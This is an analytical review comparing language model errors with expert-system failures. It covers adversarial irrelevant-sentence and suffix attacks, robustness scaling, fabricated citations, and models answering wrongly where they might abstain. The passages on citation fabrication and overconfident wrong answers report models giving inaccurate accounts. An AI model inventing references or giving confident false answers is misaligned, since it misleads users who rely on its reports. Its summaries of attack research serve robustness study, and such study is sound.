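The results for individual sentences are a fairer measure. If these results follow the order of the list above, the advice about saving multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, the remark about cats left it unchanged, and the misleading question doubled it. According to the paper's summary, however, the remark about cats more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. On average, the three sentences raised R1's error rate from 1.5% to about 2.4%. The misleading question had the largest effect, but it was also the least irrelevant of the three, since it suggested an answer and might well mislead a person too.

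CatAttack is fairly weak evidence that reasoning models are brittle, because R1 still got more than 95% of the problems right whichever sentence was added. The added sentences also more than doubled the length of 16% of its replies, which made them more expensive to compute.

Searches can also find inputs that bypass a language model's safeguards against giving harmful help, but that is a different failure from getting an answer wrong.

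### Model size and newer versions

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, provide the most systematic evidence on how model size affects robustness. They mainly tested models they had trained to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. The models were from the Pythia family, with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 14 billion. For each text that a model had classified correctly, the researchers searched for a short string of tokens that would change the model's answer when added to the end.

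Larger models were not reliably more resistant to these inputs. On film reviews, the search succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one about a fiftieth of the size. On a task that asked which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

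Adversarial training helped much more. On several tasks, five rounds cut the search's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same level, although each example took more computation. They were also more robust when the misleading text appeared a little before the end of the input. But no model was reliably robust to misleading text at the beginning, where it had not appeared in training.

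For any given model, attackers had the advantage, because their success rate rose when both sides doubled their computation. The advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less computation than attack if this trend continues. They are extrapolating from models much smaller than today's leading ones, and assuming that developers keep doing adversarial training.

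Larger size does seem to help more when nobody has searched for changes that cause errors. In *FLUKE* (2025), spelling changes in mathematics problems did much less damage to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters than to one with 8 billion, though negation remained hard even for the largest model. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) randomly changed how words were split into tokens. On multilingual mathematics, a model with 4 billion parameters lost 21% of its score and one with 14 billion lost 16%, even though their normal scores were almost the same.

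More computation when answering may also help. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes experiments in which a model does simple sums and is told to ignore an accompanying passage, where an attacker has inserted text meant to make it answer 42. Howe and colleagues cite this work as suggesting that longer reasoning can reliably improve robustness. In Go, extra search also helped KataGo but did not make it safe from attack.

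A newer model is not necessarily larger, so the effects of release date and size need separate tests. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, three generations of Llama and four of Qwen. The tasks included judging whether a film review was positive and whether one sentence followed from another. They found that robustness did not improve consistently in any of the three companies' models, and some newer versions did worse.

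Part of this result comes from the models' ordinary performance. On one of the sentence tasks, the scores of four successive versions of GPT-4 were:

| Version | Normal instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| 2 | 83.7% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 85.0% |
| 4 | 68.5% | 65.2% |

The last version did much worse with both normal and adversarial instructions, and the adversarial ones lowered its score by only another 3.3 points. Some models also lost points for formatting. On one task, Llama models expressed the right meaning but did not use the exact label the test required.

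Liu and colleagues also took their adversarial instructions and questions from existing collections, which other researchers had made using different models. A new version might resist all of these and still fail on adversarial inputs found in a new search, or it might do badly on them for reasons unrelated to adversarial weakness. The study is good evidence that developers were not steadily removing known weaknesses in these models, but it does not measure the worst case for each version. It also includes none of the leading models of late 2026.

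### Whether rule bases fail in the same way

McCarthy's cholera case was already an input chosen to cause an error. He did not need an automated search to find it, because anyone who knew how cholera kills could see what MYCIN's rules left out. Expert systems could therefore also fail badly in the worst case. But the cholera case was a real medical situation that the rules handled badly, whereas the remark about cats has nothing to do with coin flips.

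In principle, many weak pieces of evidence could also mislead a rule base. Under MYCIN's formula for combining evidence, ten findings with a certainty factor of 0.1 each combine to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. That is more than the 0.6 from rule 36, even if all ten findings reflect the same underlying fact. The linear classifier was misled in a similar way, by thousands of tiny changes that pushed the total in the same direction.

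An attacker would have had far fewer ways to manipulate MYCIN's input than a neural network's, because MYCIN accepted only short, standard answers, while a photograph has thousands of pixels and a prompt can contain any text. People had also chosen every condition in MYCIN's rules for a medical reason, whereas a trained network picks up whatever patterns reduce its loss, including some that nobody would have chosen or can see. Errors caused by tiny or irrelevant changes to the input therefore seem to occur mainly in learned systems, including image classifiers, Go programs and language models.

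## Judging whether the errors shrink as models grow

People who reject the comparison with expert systems say that language models make fewer errors as they scale. Strictly, this is a claim about larger training runs, but people often support it with results from newer models, models that reason for longer before answering, or models with a search engine. All of these changes can reduce errors, but measuring the effect of each requires a different comparison.

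| What grows | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Training run | Models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way on similar data |
| Release date | None, because a later model usually differs in size, data and training methods at once |
| Reasoning before the answer | One model, reasoning briefly and then at length |
| Tools | One model, with and without search or the ability to run code |

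The original GPT-3 models are close to ideal for studying the effect of size. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list four of them in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained by OpenAI on the same 300 billion tokens. OpenAI later trained the largest one further without changing its size, so comparing its versions isolates the effect of that further training. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses a similar design, measuring how often the same base models invent references at successive stages of training.

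Some of the clearest gains came from search and more reasoning rather than larger training runs. Search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on HalluHard, and more reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong choices on TrapQA from 23.9% to 6.2%. A sceptic can accept both results and still doubt that more training will help, but the source of the improvement matters much less to someone who just wants correct answers.

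### Fifty findings, tested again

The broadest evidence on how effects change with model release date comes from *The shelf life of LLM findings*, by the Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026). They repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the size of the effect by release date and took the line's value at the end of September 2026. A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper, and 0 means it has gone. They count a finding as expired at 0.2 or below.

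| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, fabricating citations, missing facts in the middle of a long text, abandoning a right answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | The reversal curse, errors on two-hop questions, hallucinations in niche domains, invented names of software packages |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
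| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favouring their own output when acting as judges, praising whatever the user prefers, choosing some "random" numbers too often |

The reversal curse is a model's failure to use a fact in the opposite direction from the one it learned. If the training text says that the mayor of a town is Ines Roh, the model may name her when asked about the town but fail to say which town she runs. A two-hop question requires two facts in sequence. To say where the composer of *Boléro* was born, a model has to recall that Ravel wrote it and then where Ravel was born. Niche-domain hallucinations are false statements about specialised subjects, which fewer texts cover.

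Sceptics cite findings like several of those that no longer hold as evidence of brittleness. A fabricated citation is a standard example of a model failing to detect its limits. Missing a fact because it is in the middle of a text is a form of sensitivity to small changes, since moving the fact should make no difference. "Reasoning or Reciting?" found that models had trouble with several tasks, including arithmetic in bases other than ten.

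The citation finding dates from 2023, when Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and report that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate citations. Turner (2026), in a commentary also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, says the rate for the leading models is at or approaching zero. Turner also gives an example of evidence against language models that was out of date before it appeared. A paper published in April 2026 reported that doctoral students consistently beat generative AI on certain kinds of exam question, but it tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

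A finding can count as "expired" while some models still have the fault. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so the citation finding could expire while models still invent one reference in nine. Suppose that eight of ten recent models invent no references and the other two each invent 45% of theirs. If the trend line ended at the average of the ten, 9%, the finding would count as expired, although two of the models would still have most of the original fault.

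The 44% also doesn't mean that 44% of language models' errors have disappeared, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers have a particular reason to fix famous failures. Striking results are also more likely to become famous, and some would probably look weaker if researchers repeated the test on the original model. That could explain a modest decline, but hardly the loss of four-fifths of the effect in 22 of the 50 cases.

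The estimates of how long findings last need more caution. According to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, the findings date from late 2022 to late 2025, and those that expired did so after about 16 months on average. One, that models reasoned too long about simple arithmetic, lasted only a month and a half. But the average leaves out every finding that has not expired, so it understates how long a newly discovered failure is likely to last. The first of the 20 models also came out more than a year after the oldest findings, so part of the history of those findings has to be estimated from the trend line.

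The study measures how errors change with release date, not with scale. It is good evidence that many well-known errors have shrunk in newer models, but larger training runs, better training data or training aimed at those errors could explain the trend.

### A different test of invented references

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for citations. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. The figure was 35.3% for the five models first released in 2026.

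The two tests differ because a model writing a literature review can choose to cite works it knows well, while filling a gap in a passage requires a paper on one particular point, which may be obscure. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) tested three models on who wrote various academic papers. For papers with at most two citations, the models got the authors wrong over 98% of the time. Their error rates fell steadily as citation counts rose, as one would expect from the rare-fact theorem.

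The passages were also unusually difficult. In 50 of the 69, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself a published fabrication, so there may have been no real paper that fitted. Declining would often have been the best response, but only two of the 26 models declined more than 3% of the time. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, declined 52.1% of the time and had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%. Of the references it gave, 21.3% were fabricated. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined, yet only 13.0% of its responses were fabricated. Opus 4.8's lower overall rate therefore came from declining more often, not from greater accuracy when it answered.

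The results by size come closer to testing the effect of scale. For every developer with models of different sizes, the smallest model did worst. The table shows the share of responses that named a real paper with a working identifier.

| Developer | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 13.1% | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 34.6% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 2.2% | Llama 4 Maverick: 36.5% |
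| Alibaba | Qwen3, 8 billion parameters: 0.9% | Qwen3, 235 billion parameters: 12.9% |

Topaz and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not isolate size, since the models may differ in other ways. Still, the larger models did better in every comparison, and the differences are large, which suggests that they have memorized more papers. Even the largest Qwen3 model, however, named a real paper with a working identifier only about one time in eight.

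Many of the remaining errors are harder to notice than a nonexistent paper. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the list of authors only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the model made up the others. Someone who looks up the title will find the paper and may not notice that the other authors are invented.

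Similar errors seem to remain when models use search tools. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) compared reviews by Claude, NotebookLM and Codex and found no invented references. It did find wrong page numbers, real articles with the wrong titles, and a quotation that came from a referee's comment instead of the cited article. NotebookLM altered seven quotations. The study did not test the models without tools, so it cannot show how much the tools helped.

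### Models that answered more and abstained less

The best-known evidence against steady improvement is a study by Zhou and colleagues, published in Nature in September 2024. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and tasks such as reformatting a list. They put each question in 15 natural wordings and estimated how hard people would find it. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model did not really answer).

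Larger models with more training gave more correct answers, but they also avoided far fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers to many of the ones that earlier models had avoided. Suppose an early model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and avoids 50, while its successor answers 55 correctly, gets 40 wrong and avoids 5. The successor gives many more correct answers, but also twice as many wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues found that people checking the answers often overlooked errors on difficult questions.

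Six BLOOM models and three LLaMA models came in two versions, one with further training to follow instructions and one without, so the effects of size and further training can be partly separated here. The versions with further training avoided fewer questions and gave more wrong answers. Among these versions, larger models gave more correct answers but showed no clear trend in avoidance. This suggests that models stopped avoiding questions more because of the training than because of their size.

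The drop in avoidance also doesn't show that the earlier models were better at recognising their limits. Zhou and colleagues counted a response as avoidant if the model said it could not answer, but also if it continued the text with something that was not an answer, as base models often do.

Their finding about easy questions is harder to explain away. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy at the easiest level. In a follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected examples from newer models, including o1-preview. That model unscrambled the 19-letter word "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". They chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how common it was.

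Developers have since changed course on abstention, some more than others. Google's Gemini 4 Argon now declines to answer most of the questions it would get wrong, while some other leading models still give false answers to most of the questions they can't answer correctly. So the pattern Zhou and colleagues found was not an unavoidable result of making models larger. Models have also improved on easy questions. The best now get 96% to 98% of Humanity's First Exam right on a single try, but they are still too inconsistent to be entirely reliable on easy questions.

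Zhou and colleagues also found that increasing a model's size and training it further made it more consistent when the wording changed, though some variation remained at every level of difficulty. Su and colleagues found no such benefit from size in their separator tests, so the benefit may depend on the kind of change tested.

A model can also improve in one respect while getting worse in another. Liu and colleagues found that the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards better than the versions before and after it, but was the worst of the three on both misclassification and hallucination. *The Moving Target* followed four lines of open models through three generations each and found that their scores on tests of trustworthiness shifted by much more than chance from one generation to the next, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about its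 successor.

### Inverse scaling

On some tasks, larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. In 2022, Ian McKenzie, Ethan Perez and colleagues launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find such tasks, and eleven entries won prizes. One winning task redefined familiar symbols. The model might be told that π now means 462 and then asked for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3, presumably because they had learned the usual value of π more thoroughly.

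This is better evidence about scale than a comparison of old and new models, because the contest compared different sizes within the same families. But the pattern often reversed at larger sizes. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested the eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much computation as any in the contest. As size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, only rose on one, and still fell on the other four. Including worked examples in the prompt, or having the model write out its reasoning before answering, improved performance further.

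The contest offered money for tasks on which larger models do worse, so its results are little evidence of how common inverse scaling is. The reversals matter more for the dispute with the sceptics, because anyone who projected the early decline on those six tasks forward would have wrongly expected still larger models to do worse. An error that grows with model size over one range may shrink over the next, although four of the tasks showed no sign of this.

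More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues, 2025) varied how long the same models reasoned before answering. One kind of problem asks how many fruits a person has if they have an apple and an orange, then adds an irrelevant probability that the apple is a particular variety. The answer is still two, but the Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's reasoning models resisted the distractions better but were more easily misled when a problem resembled a familiar one.

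Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to reveal such failures, so the tasks are not typical of what people ask. On TrapQA, by contrast, more reasoning greatly helped some models. The benefit seems to depend on the task. Extra reasoning can help a model recall and check a relevant fact, but it also gives an irrelevant fact more chances to affect the answer.

### Telling a patch from a general gain

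Sceptics argue that famous failures disappear because developers patch them one at a time, much as DEC's engineers kept adding and changing rules in XCON. In their account, someone posts that a chatbot cannot count the Rs in "strawberry", and the developer trains the next model on that question, which then answers correctly but still has the underlying weakness.

Fresh variants of the failure can test this. A researcher can ask about the Ts in "mattress" or the Es in an invented word, using questions written after the new model's training ended. The researcher should also give the variants to the old model, to check that they are as hard as the original question. These figures, made up for illustration, show the two possibilities:

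| | Famous question | Fresh variants |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% right | 30% right |
| New model, after a patch | 98% right | 35% right |
| New model, after a general gain | 98% right | 95% right |

A useful measure is the gain on the variants divided by the gain on the famous question. This ratio is 5/68, or about 7%, after the patch and 65/68, or about 96%, after the general gain. Most real cases will fall between these values.

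The result also depends on how much the variants differ from the original question. If a developer trains a model on thousands of letter-counting questions, it may learn to count letters in any word but still be unable to spell a word backwards. Such a model has learned much more than the answer for "strawberry", but less than a general understanding of spelling. A good test would include close variants, such as other words, and more distant ones, such as other tasks that depend on individual letters.

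Training the Go program KataGo against the ring-of-stones trick only partly fixed the weakness. Researchers in effect tested new variants of the trick after that fix and found some that still worked.

For language models, *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) comes fairly close to such a test. It creates variants of existing benchmark prompts and gives a model credit only if it follows all ten versions. On instructions about the number of words in a reply, GPT-5's score fell from 96.0% under ordinary scoring to 88.0% under the stricter rule. The score for Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83.1% to 40.0%.

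Those drops don't by themselves show a patch, because getting all ten versions right is harder than getting one right. If errors on the different versions were independent, a model with 96% accuracy would get all ten right only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰), and one with 83.1% accuracy only 16% of the time. Both models did better than that. Detecting a patch would require comparing average accuracy on the original prompts with average accuracy on the variants, for both an older and a newer model.

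Queen and Zou's study cannot settle the matter either, because they reran the original tests. But some of the failures that disappeared would be hard to fix one by one. Base 9 has 6,561 ordered pairs of numbers with up to two digits, and millions with up to four, so the practical way to get such sums right is to learn a procedure. Training aimed at arithmetic in other bases could still teach that procedure without helping with other altered rules.

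Progress on tests that developers have not seen is stronger evidence of a general gain. Topaz and colleagues used passages that were not from a famous test, and the models from 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses, compared with 55.4% across all 26 models. The researchers acknowledge that more recent training data may explain some of that difference. Newer models have also improved on AA-Omniscience's private questions, where developers cannot correct errors question by question.

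Yet the citation results also suggest the gain is incomplete. Leading models rarely invent references on the famous literature-review prompts, but models from the same year often invented one when Topaz and colleagues asked for a missing reference. The improvement looks somewhat like a patch for the famous prompts, though the second test was harder and used different models. Running both tests on the same models, old and new, would show how far the improvement carries over from the first test to the second. Developers tend to withdraw old commercial models, so for many famous failures researchers may be able to make this comparison only with open models, which they can keep and retest.

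## Comparing the causes of failure and the repairs

The other reply to the sceptics is that language models fail for different reasons from expert systems, whether or not their errors keep shrinking. Suppose, for example, that a breeder has just released a new hybrid pitcher plant, and an owner who has been giving it tap water reports that its leaves are turning yellow. Pitcher plants grow in bogs, so they need wet soil, and the minerals in tap water harm them.

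An expert system for houseplants could fail in two ways when asked about a new hybrid bog plant. If it begins by asking for the plant's name, it finds no rule for the hybrid and stops. If it asks only about symptoms, it may apply a rule that yellow leaves and wet soil mean too much water, and tell the owner to let the soil dry out. That advice is good for most houseplants but could kill this one, because whoever wrote the rule wasn't thinking of bog plants.

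A language model doesn't need a matching rule. Its training text included a lot about pitcher plants, so it will probably recommend rainwater, which is right even though none of the text mentioned this hybrid. But if the owner asks how cold the room can get, the model may give a figure that is typical of similar plants but wrong for this one. Both answers come from interpolation, which is filling a gap using similar cases.

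A gardener can find the rule about overwatering in the expert system's rule base and add an exception for bog plants. Nobody can correct the language model's false temperature that way, because no rule in the model contains it. The table compares the main causes of failure and their repairs.

| Cause | What the user sees | Repair | Cost | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system: no rule matches | The program stops | Write a new rule | An expert's and a programmer's time for every gap | New rules can interfere with old ones |
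| Expert system: a rule applies to a case its author did not foresee | A wrong answer that looks like any other | Add an exception | Small, once somebody has noticed the error | Exceptions pile up and the program becomes hard to change |
| Language model: a fact is rare or missing in the training text | A fluent invention | Retrieval (looking things up), or training to abstain | A search for each answer, or further training | Misreported sources, or right answers withheld |
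| Language model: it learned the fact but does not use it | A wrong answer, though it answers simpler questions about the fact correctly | Longer reasoning | More computation for each answer | Irrelevant details can become more distracting |
| Language model: it relies on patterns that people would ignore | A trivial change spoils a right answer | Training on altered examples | Grows with the range of changes covered | Other changes may still work |
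| Language model: one step in a long argument is wrong | A plausible but invalid result | An outside checker | Restating the work in a form that a program can check | The check covers only what someone has stated |

The repairs differ most in how much each one covers. Adding a rule to an expert system fills one gap, while giving a language model a search tool or training it to abstain can help with thousands of subjects at once. Training a language model on altered examples is the exception, since it often works like adding rules one at a time.

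### Knowledge that experts cannot state

One explanation for the different causes draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell. People recognise a friend's face immediately but could not write down a rule for doing it. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge. On this view, expert systems were bound to miss it because they contained only what experts could put into words. A neural network learns from examples, so nobody has to put the knowledge into words. Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, considers recent advances in AI a strong validation of Polanyi.

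Subbarao Kambhampati accepted part of this in "Polanyi's Revenge", a 2021 column in Communications of the ACM. He pointed out that babies recognise faces and voices long before they can reason about anything difficult, whereas AI developed in the reverse order. Computers played chess and ran expert systems first, because people had explicit knowledge of those tasks. They learned to recognise faces only once large collections of labelled examples were available.

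But Kambhampati thought that researchers had drawn the wrong lesson and now refused explicit knowledge even when they had it. One team had trained a network to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He compared this to joining a company, refusing to read its standard procedures, and trying to infer them by watching colleagues. He also traced many problems with robustness and bias to this habit. For instance, surgical ink next to harmless moles had misled a commercial system for detecting skin cancer. His column supports the view that expert systems and neural networks fail for different reasons, but also implies that adding explicit rules would repair some of the networks' faults.

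Some of the knowledge missing from expert systems was also easy to state, but people had never bothered to state it. Lenat and Marcus describe how Cyc's staff found such knowledge by taking a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asking how a reader knows that the head belongs to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. The staff then wrote down that animals have heads and barns have roofs. Even knowledge that an expert can't state may be possible to write as rules, as Kurt Fenstermacher argued in a 2005 paper whose abstract appears in *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?* For example, a linguist can write down rules of grammar that most speakers follow but can't explain.

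### An attempted proof that rules cannot be enough

Quan Cheng of Tsinghua University goes much further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, which offers a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that people could fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules would describe what it does on every input.
3. That set of rules would be equivalent to an expert system.
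4. But history shows that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules cannot describe everything the model does, which contradicts step 2.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot express.

The proof fails at step 4 because the history covers only expert systems that people built, most with a few thousand rules or fewer, while the contradiction requires every possible set of rules to be weaker. The same reasoning, applied in 1900 to the flying machines built by then, would have led to the false conclusion that no machine could ever fly across the Atlantic.

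A language model is a computer program, so a complete set of rules for it exists. With enough paper, someone could write out every multiplication and addition it performs. Cheng would reply that nobody could read them all, which is true, though each line would be simple. The argument is then about how much a person can take in. The history of expert systems provides little evidence about that, although XCON's maintainers were already struggling with about 6,200 rules.

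The conclusion also doesn't follow from the contradiction. Even if rules could not capture everything a model does, they might reproduce all of its good answers and leave out only its mistakes.

Cheng also argues, independently of expert systems, that if-then rules cannot capture quantities that continuously affect one another. The example is Cook Ding, who carves an ox perfectly in an old Chinese story. The best angle for his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how far the blade has gone in, which depends on the force he has just used. However, language models run on digital computers, which store every quantity with a limited number of digits and compute in discrete steps. If no sequence of discrete steps could approximate Cook Ding's skill, a language model could not do so either.

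Language models learn a great deal that people have found impractical to write down, which is a good explanation of why their scope is so much wider than that of expert systems. This doesn't show that language models' errors are harmless, or that explicit rules can't help correct them.

### Board positions inside an Othello network

Sceptics can accept all of this and still think that both kinds of system fail because neither has a sound model of the world, meaning an internal representation of a situation and how it changes. MYCIN had no such model of a cholera patient losing fluid. Lenat and Marcus think language models have the same gap and that it causes their mistakes in knowledge and reasoning.

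Some of the best evidence against them comes from Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or E3. They did not give the network the board or the rules.

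After training, Othello-GPT's top choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of possible games that open with C5. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to use the network's internal activity to classify each square of the board as black, white or empty. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A probe might find information that the network does not use, so they also changed the activity until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. The network's predictions then shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

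Simpler probes had failed at first because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and that a simple probe can read this. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the research with seven families of language models and reported more direct evidence for the same conclusion. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to find legal moves, a simple procedure that nobody programmed into it.

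### A network that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, got a much less encouraging result with planets. They trained a 109-million-parameter network on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, even for solar systems it had not seen.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. A program searched for the formula that best described the network's answers in each of five samples, and it found a different one every time. One formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). In three of the five, the force did not depend on distance. When they gave a simple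 method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the search was capable of finding it.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three then-leading models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. For each system, the models received 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict its size at the rest. Most of their answers were poor. All three could surely have produced Newton's law if prompted for it, but the prompt did not mention that the numbers were forces, and a physicist might not have recognised them either. This small experiment is weak evidence that the models lacked the law and somewhat better evidence that they failed to apply it.

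In the same paper, Vafa and colleagues question the Othello results. They trained a network to reconstruct the board, and it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board that allowed exactly the right moves. They suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to choose a legal move. This is compatible with what Li and colleagues found, since an error rate of 1.7% means an average of about one wrong square per 64-square board.

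Another of their tests assigned each board a random label and checked whether the network gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1 (perfect), it scored about 0.70 whether or not it had first trained on Othello games. This suggests learning the game had not taught it to treat sequences that lead to the same board alike. But prior training on the game raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% at learning to tell which colour had more discs, so it must have learned something about the board that it could use in a new task.

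In a reply to the planet experiment by Vafa and colleagues, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the network represented positions poorly. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, neighbouring bins were no more alike to the network than distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. A network needs accurate positions for two bodies to calculate the distance between them.

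Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary coordinates and added small errors to the positions during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions the network received. Two are enough for Newton's method, because together they give a planet's position and velocity. The table shows how accurately a simple probe could read two kinds of information from the network, where 1 is perfect.

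| Past positions available | Force on the planet | Shape of its elliptical orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. It also predicted better than the network with two positions, since one bad measurement matters less among a hundred. So training for prediction can favour a model that predicts well but does not contain the underlying law. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's law, and they probed for quantities they already knew about, so they did not show that a network would discover an unknown law unaided.

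Together, these experiments count against the strong claim that networks only memorise surface patterns, but they also give good reason to doubt that accurate predictions show an accurate model of the world. Expert systems and language models can both give right answers for reasons that fail elsewhere, but the causes differ. MYCIN had no model of fluid loss because nobody had written one, whereas a network may build a partial model without anyone writing it, but improves that model only as far as training rewards the improvement.

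### Looking things up, abstaining and checking

Retrieval is the most direct repair for missing facts. A program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, so the owner of the pitcher plant could get the right temperature from the breeder's web page. When the facts change, someone updates the page, and nobody has to retrain the model, or rewrite rules as XCON's maintainers did. But this only works if the page exists and is correct, and the model reads it properly. Even with search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated often on HalluHard.

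Training a model to abstain helps when there is no answer to find. Gemini 4 Argon's results suggest that caution can work well on short factual questions, though it loses some right answers. MYCIN's builders could have made it more cautious only by foreseeing the cases they had missed.

Neither repair is enough for a long argument in which one bad step invalidates the conclusion. A separate program that accepts or rejects the result is better for such arguments.

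Suppose one in a thousand of a model's attempted proofs is right, and a checker accepts every right one. If the checker also accepts one wrong attempt in a hundred, as a tired human reader might, about 91% of the accepted proofs will be wrong. If it accepts only one wrong attempt in a million, about 0.1% of them will be wrong, even though the model is no more reliable.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

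In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used this approach to prove the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The work took months of repeated attempts under expert guidance, according to an article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines such a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

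The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. They confirmed four things:

- Lean's mathematical library states the hypothesis correctly.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves that statement and no other.
- Several independent checkers accept the proof.

The last point matters because Lean once had a bug that could have made it accept a false proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

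*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports another set of checks, in which all 175,187 files passed and a second checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the theorems depend. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of only about 76,000 lines, also written with Claude, and it passed too.

None of the mistakes Claude made along the way remain in the steps the proof needs. The part that checks those steps works much like the inference engine of an expert system, since it only applies fixed rules to explicit statements. Expert systems failed because their rules did not fit the world, and rarely because they applied a rule incorrectly. A mathematical proof avoids that main cause of failure because it only has to follow from its axioms.

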